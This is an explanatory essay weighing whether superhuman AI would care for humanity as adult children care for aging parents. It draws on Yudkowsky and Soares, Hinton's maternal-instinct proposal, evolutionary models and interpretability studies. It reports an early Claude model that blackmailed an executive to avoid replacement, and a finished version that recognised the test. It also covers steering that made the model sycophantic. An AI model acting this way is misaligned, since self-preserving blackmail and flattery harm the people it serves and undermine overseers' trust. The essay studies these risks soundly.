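# Disanalogies Between Aging Parents and a Humanity Outpaced by Advanced AI

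## The comparison between aging parents and an outpaced humanity

The elder-care analogy compares powerful artificial intelligence (AI) to an adult child and humanity to that child's aging parents. Parents have and raise a child, the child comes to surpass them, and the child often looks after them once they can no longer manage alone. Some people hope that AI systems more capable than humans will likewise look after the species that built them.

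Filial care is the care that grown children give their parents. The stronger party that provides for another is the carer, the weaker party is the dependent, and the capability gap is the difference between them in what they can understand, plan and do. Written out as an argument, the hope runs like this:

1. Parents make a child, raise it and pass on their values.
2. The child surpasses its parents.
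3. The grown child cares for them.
4. People make AI systems and train them on human writing and human judgments.
5. AI systems may surpass people.
6. So AI systems may care for people.

The comparison is loose even in how one party overtakes the other. Aging parents lose abilities they once had, while humanity could stay as capable as it is today and still fall far behind. It would then depend on AI because AI systems ran the things it needs, not because it had become frail.

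### Who holds the hope

Nicolas Berggruen's *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-Intelligent Child?* (2021), an essay first published in The Washington Post, comes closest to stating the hope in full. Berggruen regards AI systems as humanity's offspring because they absorb its culture, including its prejudices. He wants them to "venerate us rather than slay us", and he proposes to instill filial piety in them, the reverence for parents that Confucius taught. Confucius held that feeding one's parents is not enough, since people also feed their dogs and horses. By that standard, an AI that kept humanity fed, housed and healthy could still lack filial piety.

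Berggruen also wants AI systems to feel attachment, so that they keep turning to their elders even when they could do without them. The attachment that matters for filial care is a lasting emotional bond to particular individuals that motivates care without calculating the return. Berggruen then asks for fidelity to society and the species as a whole, which is different, because a daughter's bond with her own mother does not make her devoted to old people in general. He offers no method for producing either kind of loyalty and concedes that his view may sound "bizarrely romantic".

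Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's experimental laboratory Google X who wrote *Scary Smart*, compares AI to a grown child. In a 2022 interview on the webcast of the finance company Walker & Dunlop, he described an Indian family whose child builds a successful business in Silicon Valley and then goes home to take care of the family. He said AI could be that child, or it could be one who decides that its parents are awful and never wants to see them again. Gawdat thinks the outcome will depend on the example people set. He argues that machines learn their values from what people post and do, so people should behave like good parents in front of their kids, and he thinks even two percent of them could make a difference. Hugo Rifkind, who interviewed him about the book, summarized his position as loving the machines and hoping they love us back, "because we're their mums and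 their dads". Rifkind was only half convinced. He asked why everyone else would change their behavior if the few thousand people who direct AI will not. Gawdat replied that getting everyone else to change was no easier, but that it was the only way.

Part of Gawdat's optimism doesn't depend on the family comparison. He expects mature machines to share what he calls the intelligence of life itself, which favors abundance, and so to want humans around much as they would want gazelles and tigers around. Children don't look after their parents for that reason. Two of his other claims are among the strongest objections to his own comparison. He expects machines to become a billion times smarter than people by the 2040s, a gap he likens to the one between Einstein and a fly. The son who comes home from California is not that much smarter than his parents. Gawdat also points out that when a human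 corrects one self-driving car, every other car learns the lesson, which doesn't happen when parents correct a son.

In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they have heard the same hope from people. They reject it. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a related comparison when he called future machines humanity's "mind children". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) recounts how the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton reverses the roles, with AI as the mother and humanity as the baby.

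A larger literature compares creating AI to raising a child but does not extend the comparison to the parents' old age. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, trace the comparison to Alan Turing's "child machines" of 1950. They also cite the futurist J. C. Glenn, who compares today's narrow AI to small children, human-level AI to teenagers and superintelligence to adults. They propose starting with strong guidance and handing over decisions step by step as the system shows that it is cooperative. But they distrust schemes in which the AI serves human goals and gets nothing in return, because they argue that without reciprocal incentives it has no robust reason to keep cooperating, especially once it is the superior party.

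Care for aging parents looks like a counterexample to that claim. Many children care for a parent with advanced dementia even though the parent has little left to offer. Whether the example applies to AI depends on why those children continue to provide care.

### When a difference matters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument by analogy as one that starts from known similarities between two cases, notes a further feature of the first, and infers that the second has that feature or something like it. Counting similarities and differences does not show whether the inference is good, because some of them are irrelevant to the conclusion. Most of the differences one could list between an AI system and a grown child are irrelevant in this way.

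The encyclopedia describes a better test, from the philosopher Paul Bartha. Bartha first requires a clear connection, within the familiar case, between the known similarities and the feature one wants to carry over to the new case. That connection determines which features matter. He then asks whether the same connection could hold in the new case, or whether one of those features is known to be missing there.

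A line of British court cases shows the test at work. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The court argued that the maker owed her reasonable care because carelessness could foreseeably hurt her and she had no chance to inspect the drink first. A later court extended the duty by analogy to a firm whose negligent repair brought down a lift, even though lifts and ginger beer have almost nothing in common. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and even knew about the defects, which removed the reason for the duty.

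The elder-care analogy needs to specify what makes grown children look after their parents. Some differences, such as an AI system's lack of a birthday, are irrelevant, but its lack of attachment may defeat the analogy if attachment is what produces the care. Even then, the argument can hold, because something else may produce care in place of attachment. A hired nurse starts with no bond to her patient, but her wages, training and supervision can still lead her to provide good care. In an AI system, the most likely substitute is a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way, whatever its origin and whether or not the system feels anything. Assessing each difference therefore requires checking whether the missing feature produces care among humans and whether something else could produce it in AI.

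Passing both checks would still not make the hope probable. The encyclopedia distinguishes arguments that give a conclusion some degree of probability from those that show only that it deserves investigation. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that, like the Earth, other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and concluded that it was not unreasonable to think them inhabited. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the inference because people knew so little about the properties that might matter. His objection applies here too, because nobody has yet observed an AI system caring for a humanity it has far outpaced.

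### How developers train, copy and replace a model

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is a large network of simple calculations whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of what comes next. In later stages, the developer adjusts them again so that the model gives answers that human raters prefer or that conform to a written set of principles, often called a constitution. Any caring disposition a model has comes from this training.

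The disposition can also be shallow, which makes it much easier to undo than a kind upbringing. Mossakowski and Grass describe the later stages of training as a relatively thin layer over what the model absorbed first, and they cite an experiment in which 340 further training examples were enough to remove a model's protections.

Developers normally leave a model's weights unchanged once it is in use. *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory* (Reser, 2022) lists contemporary AI's inability to keep learning after training as a limitation. This also undercuts the advice of Gawdat, who told his interviewer that after launch only the data the public supplies influences a machine, not developers or regulators. For today's language models, nearly the opposite is true. A user's good manners don't change the weights, and they affect a later model only if a developer collects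 the conversation and trains on it. If anyone is in the parent's role, it is the companies that choose the training data and decide which answers to reward.

A model's weights are a file that a developer can load onto as many machines as it can afford. Each running copy starts with the same dispositions and differs from the others only in the instructions, conversations and stored notes in its context.

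Developers also replace their models with more capable successors, which is called supersession. The successor may come from a new round of training with different data and rewards, which makes the comparison with a child much weaker. A child who learns a lesson remains the same person, as Croeser and Eckersley observe in *Theories of Parenting and their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), whereas retraining a model may discard its memories and experiences. Mossakowski and Grass suggest letting AI agents keep their memories across updates, which would help with continuity but would not guarantee that the successor has the same values.

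### Five supports of filial care

At least five circumstances usually help when an adult child looks after a parent. They occur together so regularly in families that people can easily mistake them for one thing, love.

The most obvious disanalogy is attachment. Someone caring for their aging parents has known them for a lifetime and helps without calculating the return. Training may give an AI system a disposition to help, but the system has not become attached to anyone through evolution or a childhood.

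The carer also expects to grow old and need help, and so has a reason to uphold the custom of caring for aging parents and to let their own children see them do it. An AI system does not age as humans do, although a newer system may replace it.

The two cases also differ in duration. Care for a parent may last ten exhausting years, but the carer knows it will end. Humanity has no comparable lifespan, so an AI system would have to go on caring indefinitely.

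An adult child is only modestly more capable than an aging parent. They speak the same language and have the same kind of body. A parent who can no longer handle money may still notice that some is missing and complain to a neighbor or a doctor. Advanced AI could become so much more capable than people that they could not tell whether it was caring for them well or badly.

Finally, most parents have a few identifiable children. Everyone knows who should visit, a sister can step in when a brother doesn't, and one family's troubles don't spread to the family next door. The AI "child" may be a great many copies that are prone to the same faults, with no copy clearly responsible.

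These circumstances help in different ways, so a substitute for one may not replace the others. Attachment and the prospect of old age give the carer a motive. The limited duration limits the burden. The modest gap and the small number of children allow somebody to notice bad care and correct it. A well-trained disposition might replace the missing motive, but there might still be nobody able to check on the carer.

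### How often care fails among humans

It would be unfair to hold AI to a standard that families do not meet. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines abuse of older people as an act, or a failure to act appropriately, that harms or distresses an older person within a relationship where that person could expect trust. This includes physical, sexual, psychological and financial abuse, neglect and abandonment. WHO's *Abuse of older people* (2024) reports that about one in six people aged 60 and over (15.7 percent) suffered such abuse in the past year in community settings, which exclude nursing homes and similar institutions. The estimate comes from a 2017 review of 52 studies in 28 countries. Psychological abuse was the most common kind (11.6 percent), followed by financial abuse (6.8 percent) and neglect (4.2 percent).

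This figure shows that mistreatment is common inside relationships of trust, where most of the five supports are usually present. It doesn't measure how often children fail to care for their parents, because it also covers spouses and anyone else in a position of trust, and it includes many people in their sixties who need no looking after. It also misses the son who lives abroad and never calls, unless somebody counts that as neglect.

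The risk factors for elder abuse weaken the analogy more than the headline figure does. WHO lists physical dependence and cognitive impairment among the factors that make an older person more likely to be abused. Filial care is therefore least reliable for the most helpless parents, and a badly outpaced humanity would be more like those parents than like a healthy 65-year-old.

Paid care provides some evidence of how well substitutes work. In a review of studies from institutions, 64.2 percent of staff admitted to some form of abuse in the past year. That figure is not comparable to the 15.7 percent, because it measures the share of staff who committed abuse rather than the share of residents who suffered it, and one worker may look after dozens of people. But most of those institutions presumably paid, trained and supervised their staff, and this did not prevent the abuse.

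## Filial love as a product of evolution: Yudkowsky and Soares on AI and its "parents"

Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with today's methods would kill everyone, doubt that such a system would ever become attached to its makers. They think humans feel filial love because of details of their evolution that AI doesn't share. If an AI did develop something like filial love, they think it would probably be distorted, and people would be in a lot of trouble.

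### From long childhoods to care for parents

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their explanation with childhood. Mammals put a lot of effort into raising their young, and early humans put in more than most because large brains need a lot of energy and take years to grow. Early humans also lived in groups, which let them fend off large predators, hunt big animals, share meat before it spoiled and learn to use tools by watching others. In these groups, a half-grown child could mind a younger sibling, and an old woman could look after children and teach them what she knew. An adult who kept a parent alive could therefore benefit genetically, because the parent might raise more of the adult's siblings or help bring up the adult's children. Cultures that encouraged such care had an advantage for the same reason.

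Yudkowsky and Soares say that none of this is likely to be true of AI. They dismiss some of the items too quickly, since language models learn by imitation and developers invest a great deal in them. But the last step is missing, because keeping a human parent alive could leave more copies of the child's genes, whereas keeping humans alive does not in itself spread an AI system's weights. Developers keep and copy the models that customers like, and customers like being treated well, but this is a weak substitute. It selects for whatever pleases people during a conversation, and it stops working once people no longer choose which systems run.

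The essay also points out that filial care is rare. Almost all mammals and birds look after their young, but the young look after their parents in only a few species, and not even in all primates. Yudkowsky and Soares link filial care to cooperative breeding, in which grown offspring stay with the family and help raise later young. They give no figures, but according to *Alloparenting by Helpers in Striped Hyena (Hyaena hyaena)*, researchers have reported such helpers in only about 1 percent of mammal species.

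Even that figure probably overstates the case for filial care. *Individual variation explains ageing patterns in a cooperatively breeding bird* describes how, in most cooperatively breeding birds, offspring remain on their parents' territory and help them breed. In *Helpers compensate for age‐related declines in parental care and offspring survival*, Hammers, Kingma and colleagues (2021) found that in one such species helpers make up for the poorer care that aging parents give their chicks. That is a kind of help for an old parent, but it benefits the chicks. A woman who spoon-feeds her ninety-year-old father is doing something different, because he isn't raising children.

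The rarity of filial care among animals is, by itself, little evidence about AI. An AI system isn't an animal drawn at random, and it learns from the writing of humans, one of the few species that care for their aging parents. The rarity is useful mainly as a clue to how hard it is to meet the conditions that produce such care.

### Why an old parent is a weak target for selection

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favors helping a relative. The condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is

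rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and r is their relatedness, the probability that they share a given gene through common descent. r is one half for a parent and child, or for full siblings.

Suppose a young woman can give her mother food, but doing so means raising one fewer child herself, so C = 1. If the mother is still fertile and the food lets her raise three more children, then rB = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This is greater than C, so selection favors the gift. Thirty years later, the mother can have no more children. r is still 0.5, but B is now 0, even though the food may save her life. rB is therefore 0, and selection works against the gift whenever C is above zero.

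Now suppose the old woman looks after children. Thanks to the food, she lives long enough to save one of her daughter's children, which reduces the cost C to 0. She also enables the daughter's full sister to raise one more child, which adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Selection favors the gift again, but only because the grandmother helps the young.

Garay, Számadó and colleagues (2018), in *Caring for parents*, built a fuller model of the same situation. They turned the commandment to honor one's father and mother into a biological rule, that individuals in their fertile years should give some of their resources to parents who are past theirs, and asked when families that follow it outgrow families that don't. Each family in the model has a table of birth and survival rates by age, from which one can calculate its long-term growth. Supporting a grandmother lowers the birth rate of the generation that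 pays for it. The rule spreads when

a₂₁ω₂(b − ω₃) > ω₁

where a₂₁ is how effectively a grandparent's help improves the survival of children, ω₂ is the survival rate of parents, b is the most that support can do for a grandparent's survival, ω₃ is a grandparent's survival without support, and ω₁ is the average survival of children without the extra help. The left side is a product, so it is zero if any factor is zero. A grandmother who does nothing for the children makes a₂₁ zero. One who would live just as long without support makes the bracket zero. Garay and colleagues also observe that this kind of care can evolve only in a species whose members outlive their fertility, and so they find its rarity "hardly surprising".

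Yudkowsky and Soares think old people were probably worth feeding because they taught vital knowledge. This is a problem for the elder-care analogy. People are useful to AI systems now because they write training text, build chips and run power plants. As the capability gap widens, people would have less to contribute, and care that depended on their usefulness would fade just as they came to need it.

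But human care doesn't seem to track the return very closely. In *An evolutionary perspective on kin care directed up the generations*, Arnot and Mace (2021) tested the model on 934 British women aged 55 or 56, each with a living parent and at least one grandchild. If the evolutionary benefit of helping parents comes through further children, women who can still have children should help more. After adjusting for employment, health, the parents' ages and other factors, Arnot and Mace estimated that women who had stopped menstruating spent about 35 percent less time helping their parents than women who hadn't, and 55 percent more time looking after grandchildren.

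The finding about parents is fragile. The plausible range for women who had stopped menstruating runs from 3 to 57 percent less time spent helping parents, and by Arnot and Mace's own criterion a model that ignores menstruation fits the data almost as well. Before the adjustments, these women gave more help, a median of two hours a week compared with one hour for women who still menstruated. Only 98 women still menstruated, and at 55 hardly any of them would have had another baby. Having a job predicted about 65 percent less help for parents, a much bigger difference than menstrual status predicted.

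Surprisingly many of these women helped, given that their parents were in their early eighties on average and few people that age can do much to help with small children. Garay and colleagues suggest that selection may have left people with an innate tendency to honor their parents even where the conditions that favored it no longer hold. If so, filial care can outlast the advantage that produced it, and an AI system without an evolutionary history might still care for people if some other process gave it the disposition.

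### The detached lever

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* had already rejected the idea that a kind upbringing could be that process. The title refers to a scene from an old science-fiction show that someone had described to him. In the show, aliens can fly straight through asteroid belts because their ships dematerialize. The heroes capture one of these ships, and their captain pries a lever off its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialize too.

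The lever in the joke did nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake about children when they credit parental treatment with the whole result. He thinks they do this because the treatment is visible and varies from family to family, while the machinery in the child's brain is hidden and much the same in every child.

Yudkowsky's biological example is an animal that grows a thick coat when the weather turns cold. A coat that grows only in the cold takes more genetic machinery than one that always grows, even though the cold seems to produce it, because the animal must also sense the cold and grow fur in response. Returning kindness for kindness is also a conditional response. Yudkowsky thinks humans evolved it because it benefited creatures who dealt with each other repeatedly. He notes that it isn't reliable even in humans, since unconditional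 kindness can produce a spoiled child and many abused children grow up to be decent adults. A fish raised as a Mormon wouldn't become one, and a machine built to maximize the number of paperclips would still try to maximize paperclips if loving parents raised it.

He concluded from this that it should be easier to build an AI that is nice unconditionally than one that becomes nice if people treat it well, so anyone who can't build the first kind certainly can't build the second.

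Yudkowsky's essay is dated in assuming that a slighted AI would hate its programmers and plot rebellion only if they explicitly programmed it to. Similar behavior has since appeared without such code. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. In one fictional scenario, the model played a company's email assistant and discovered that a new system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs.

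Training on human text had apparently given the model enough machinery to react to a threat roughly as a desperate employee might. Yudkowsky's main point still stands, because the effect of any treatment depends on what is already inside the system, though in language models that comes largely from people.

### Care learned from human writing

The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that a model may learn to care for others from human writing. To predict what a frustrated customer will write next, a model needs some internal stand-in for frustration. It likewise needs a stand-in for what a daughter feels when she writes about her mother's dementia, and the training text contains many such accounts. On one account, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) calls the persona selection model, a language model learns many characters from its text, and later training picks out a helpful assistant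 whose traits come from those characters. If kind people in human writing also tend to look after those who depend on them, a model trained to play a kind character may acquire that habit too.

Garay and colleagues' model lends this some support, because it works equally well whether children inherit the habit of supporting their parents through genes or through culture. To the extent that filial care is cultural, much of it is written down, and a language model can learn it from text without a long childhood.

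Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the reply and don't expect human preferences to "rub off" like this. They expect an AI's preferences to relate to human ones in some tangential and complicated way. In a second companion essay, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they guess that picking up a bit of concern for whatever one encounters is a human quirk, perhaps due to peer pressure and a tribal past.

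The guess may underestimate how directly language models imitate. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay stresses that human children don't simply copy what they hear, and that children who grow up among a jumble of half-languages come out speaking a proper grammatical one. The first stage of training a language model is much closer to plain copying, because it rewards only predicting the text. But a model can predict what a caring person would write without caring itself. The same text also teaches it to write the nephew who empties his aunt's bank account, and later training has to make one character more likely than the other. The character that developers select is also more like a hired assistant than a son. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which documents that portrayed AI systems as aligned (acting as people intend) or misaligned pushed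 the trained model in the same direction, and the effect survived later training. So a model may also learn its role from what people write about machines, which includes many stories about robot uprisings. Developers can add care on purpose, but it would then come from their choices rather than from imitation.

### What researchers have found inside the models

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having it write roughly a dozen short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, such as "loving", "calm" and "desperate". They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted what the emotions had in common. This left a characteristic pattern for each emotion, called an emotion vector. They could then test whether a vector affected what the model did by adding it to the model's activity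 or subtracting it, a technique called steering.

In the blackmail scenario, a small push toward "desperate" raised the rate from 22 to 72 percent, and a push toward "calm" lowered it to zero. The researchers also had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and turned its choices into ratings like those used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

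The vector most relevant to filial care is "loving". When users wrote to the model about being fired, ignoring chest pains or being afraid of AI, this vector rose as the model was about to answer, whatever mood the user was in. Sofroniew and colleagues think the model largely inherits such patterns from its first stage of training, partly because they look similar before and after the later stages. That supports the imitation reply, though the text alone didn't produce all of the model's reluctance to do harm. The two versions of the model preferred mostly the same activities, but the finished one liked misaligned and unsafe tasks less.

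None of this amounts to attachment. The vectors track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the model uses the same ones for the user, itself and characters in a story. The researchers searched for a lasting emotional state that belonged to one character and didn't find a convincing one, though they note their methods could have missed one. A grieving son is still grieving while he reads a cheerful email, but the model might produce sad replies throughout a conversation only because it draws on the earlier messages each time it writes.

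Critics think even the phrase "functional emotions", which Sofroniew and colleagues use for these patterns, claims too much. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) require an emotion to temporarily reorganize how the whole system works, as fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to run. They don't require it to involve feelings or a body. They see no such reorganization in Claude, and conclude that Anthropic found learned concepts of emotions rather than emotions themselves. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that evidence of emotion in the system itself would have to track that system's own history in ways that the human concepts in its training text can't explain. Evidence of attachment to a particular person would have to meet that standard, since attachment grows out of a shared past.

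A disposition needs less, because it only has to make the system act reliably. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using the dictator game, in which a player receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. The model gave 46.4 percent, compared with about 28 percent on average for people. It gave 49.1 percent when the prompt told it to act as a generous person, and 22.1 percent when that one word was changed to selfish.

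Zhang and colleagues identified 2,048 internal features, a tiny fraction of the total, that distinguished generous runs from selfish ones. Altering the features tied to strategy, such as "split" and "equal", changed the giving substantially, while altering those tied to sentiment had little effect. So this model's generosity seems to depend mostly on something like a fairness norm and very little on anything resembling warmth. Steering had similar effects in other games. In one where the model could entrust money to a partner, it invested 16.4 percent by default, 43.2 percent when steered toward generosity and 2.8 percent when steered toward selfishness. The same steering hardly changed its answers to three reasoning puzzles, so the effect wasn't simply that the model gave larger numbers.

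The model had no use for the money, so it gave up nothing by being generous, whereas a daughter who cuts her working hours to care for her father loses income. People also don't usually become half as generous because someone changes a word in their instructions.

### A distorted version of care

Even if imitation did produce some kind of care, Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it to go wrong. They reason from human evolution. Natural selection in effect trained people to leave as many descendants as possible, but people ended up wanting things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sex and sweet food, and they use contraception without regret. In the same way, an AI trained to love its parents would at best come to care about things that went along with filial care during training. It could understand what people mean by loving one's parents and still pursue its own version.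 Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that freezes people in amber, keeps them alive against their will or gives them a comfortable last generation.

Their second essay extends the point to an AI that wants free people to get what they want. Such an AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. The AI's other preferences would also interfere. Many people who love nature would rid it of the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that loved humanity might likewise want to change some things about it. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and conclude that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target and that a near miss could be catastrophic.

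The experiments on Claude include a small example of care going wrong. One user claimed to have painted a flood six months before it happened and was now afraid to paint disasters. Normally the model suggested that this was a coincidence and proposed testing it by having the user seal a specific, dated painting in front of a witness. When the researchers turned up the "loving" vector, the model told the user to stop fearing the gift and paint hopeful scenes instead. Turning the vector down made the model blunter. This steering was artificial, but the vector was also active when the unsteered model was too supportive of an unlikely claim. The model's learned version of love included telling people what they want to hear, as the children of many aging parents have also done.

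However, the comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks. Natural selection couldn't inspect what people wanted and correct it, while developers can, to some extent, train away the distortions they see in a model. In one example, a user told a model that they had stopped talking to most people because only the model understood them. A version from before the later stages of training said it was honored by the user's trust and mixed its concern with talk of their special connection. The finished model said plainly that cutting off family was a warning sign.

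They can't do so for one that appears only when a system has options that no test has offered it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humane behavior in training reveals little about what an AI would do once it could reshape the world, and they doubt that an early concern for people would survive once the AI began to reflect on and modify itself. The experiments can't settle this, since they cover one superseded model and one small one. Greater ability also makes the tests harder to interpret. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail scenario because the finished version was too likely to recognize the test and never blackmailed anyone.

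## Building care in by training: Hinton's maternal proposal

If care won't arise in AI by default, developers might train it in. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed this in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Egan reported the talk for CNN in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton said that companies were trying to keep people dominant over submissive AI systems, and that this would fail because much smarter systems could control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He expects any smart AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control. He therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it still cares about people once it is smarter than they are.

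Hinton has repeated the proposal since, including in his Gödel Lecture in Vienna in October 2026. In Las Vegas he said it wasn't clear to him how to do it technically. When someone asked him that November whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really", according to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*.

### A baby instead of an aging parent

Hinton chose a mother and her baby because he knows no other case of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing". A mother with dementia also seems to have some control over her son when he rearranges his week because she keeps phoning, but a baby's control is more secure. Dependence makes old people more likely to suffer abuse, whereas a baby's helplessness normally prompts its mother to help. The capability gap between mother and baby is also closer to the one Hinton fears between AI and humans. A mother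 feeds her newborn at night even though it can't talk, pay her or threaten her.

Changing the roles also weakens the comparison because babies grow up, and a mother spends the hardest years preparing her child to do without her. If AI kept pulling ahead, people would stay in the baby's position.

The change doesn't avoid the objection from evolution either. Hamilton's rule favors helping a baby much more than an old parent, because the baby has its whole reproductive life ahead of it. But the rule gives no reason to expect either kind of care in a system without genes, which is why Hinton wants engineers to supply the instinct.

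Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs the startup World Labs, told CNN the next day that Hinton had framed the problem the wrong way. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection has force, because a baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. Its cry gets her out of bed, but she decides what it eats and where it lives. Hinton had already given a reply of sorts in his talk, saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." In his view, people won't get to keep the agency that Li wants to preserve.

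Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive and now runs the startup Softmax, suggested a third option at the same conference. He would build collaborative relationships between people and AI rather than try to instill human values. This approach seems most promising while people still have something to contribute. In November, Hinton conceded that there might be other ways to coexist with superintelligent AI, but said the maternal approach was the only one he could see.

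A columnist at TechCentral.ie (2026) calls the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but the proposal would be the same if Hinton had said "parental". Hinton, quoted in the column, prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother", but developers do something close to firing a model whenever they replace it with a successor.

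Hinton has a more detailed answer to the worry that an AI able to edit its own code could delete the instinct. Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, reported it from the Starmus festival in Tenerife. Hinton said that a mother may want to sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. The reasoning is sound up to a point, since someone who cares about a baby will judge a change to her own motives by what it would do to the baby. But it assumes that the care already outweighs the wish to sleep, and the human case doesn't test that assumption because mothers have never been able to delete their instincts. An AI whose care was slightly distorted would have the same reason to protect the distortion.

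### A small world with thirsty people

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a November 2026 preprint by Csaba Balogh of Semmelweis University in Hungary, investigates whether training can instill care in a machine. Balogh argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so in his experiments one network raises another. He calls the networks mother and child, but teacher and learner are less confusing names, because the network he calls the child is the one that would grow up to be the mother in Hinton's proposal.

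The learner acts in a very small simulated world with a few people who sometimes get thirsty. It has two steps to serve each request for water. It can also earn a reward by doing its own task, or a larger reward by doing a faster version that leaves no time for helping. Giving clean water to the right person earns a reward of 3, as thanks. Some of the water is poisoned, and the learner can use a step to replace it.

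Balogh fixed in advance a list of harms that the learner cannot edit. An action scores 0 if anyone receives poisoned water, 0.2 if a request expires, and 1 if neither happens.

The learner then acquires a measure of acceptability, which scores each action between 0 and 1. The score depends on the worst harm the learner might have to accept after taking that action, assuming it does its best from then on. Suppose the water is poisoned and a request has two steps left. If the learner does its own task now, nobody is harmed yet, so the immediate grade is 1. But one step later, it can only hand over poison or let the request expire. Letting it expire is the lesser harm, so doing its own task scores 0.2. Replacing the water first leaves time to serve clean water, so that action scores 1.

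Finally, a veto limits the learner to actions that score at least 0.5, or to the highest-scoring actions if none reaches 0.5. Among the permitted actions, the learner takes the one that gives it the highest reward. In the example, it has to replace the water.

During the upbringing, the teacher checks every action the learner proposes. If the action is harmful, the teacher ends that attempt without reward and does the right thing itself. Balogh trains the learner's measure to match the teacher's judgments and keeps the learner's own reward from influencing it. The measure sorts every combination of situation and action into one of 27 roles, based on factors such as whether someone needs help, how much time is left and whether the water is clean. Because it uses roles rather than names, it also works for people the learner has never met. A measure trained with two people gave the right permissions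 in a world with 128.

### A learner that ignores the recipient

Balogh's first theorem explains why he had to supply the harms from outside. It concerns a learner that tries to maximize only its own return,

J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here θ is the set of the learner's adjustable parameters, r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for its own task when it takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum is over all time steps t, and E is the average over everything that might happen.

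The formula doesn't depend on whether an outcome counts as harm to the thirsty person. By Theorem 1, if the learning rule uses only J and the starting parameters, relabeling the harms doesn't change what the learner learns. The labels don't appear in J, so they can't affect the first update. The second update therefore starts from the same parameters as before, and the same reasoning applies to every later update. Balogh confirmed this by inverting every label, so that harmful outcomes counted as harmless and harmless ones as harmful, and the learner's behavior developed identically.

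In a later trial, a learner without the measure poisoned almost nobody because it almost never gave anyone water. It let requests expire at a rate of 0.354 per step, about thirty times the lowest rate a perfect helper could achieve.

The theorem is nearly obvious once stated. It counts against the hope that an AI trained purely to do its job will start to care about people as it gets better at the job. As Balogh is careful to say, it doesn't show that care can't arise from richer training, or that what a language model knows about care has no effect. Language models learn from text by people who object to being hurt, and from raters who dislike cruel answers, so information about harm does enter their training.

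One could tie the learner's job to people's welfare by rewarding it for helping or penalizing it for harm. Hinton described the goal as AI that cares about us "more than it cares about itself", but Balogh's calculations suggest that "more" may not be enough. If harming someone brings a penalty of c and helping brings a reward of 3, the learner will prefer harm whenever the reward for its own task exceeds 3 + c. A penalty of 10 fails once the task reward exceeds 13, and a penalty of 1,000 fails above 1,003. The veto has no such threshold, because it determines what is permitted before the learner's reward is considered.

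A penalty can work if the learner's possible gain is limited. If its own values always lie between −M and M, a penalty greater than 2M is enough. But that limit is hard to rely on in a system that keeps getting better at finding opportunities.

### Whether the care lasted

In one test, Balogh removed the teacher, put the learner among four people instead of two, and raised the reward for its own task from 2 to 60 while it kept learning. In all five runs, harm stayed at the unavoidable level of about 0.012 per step.

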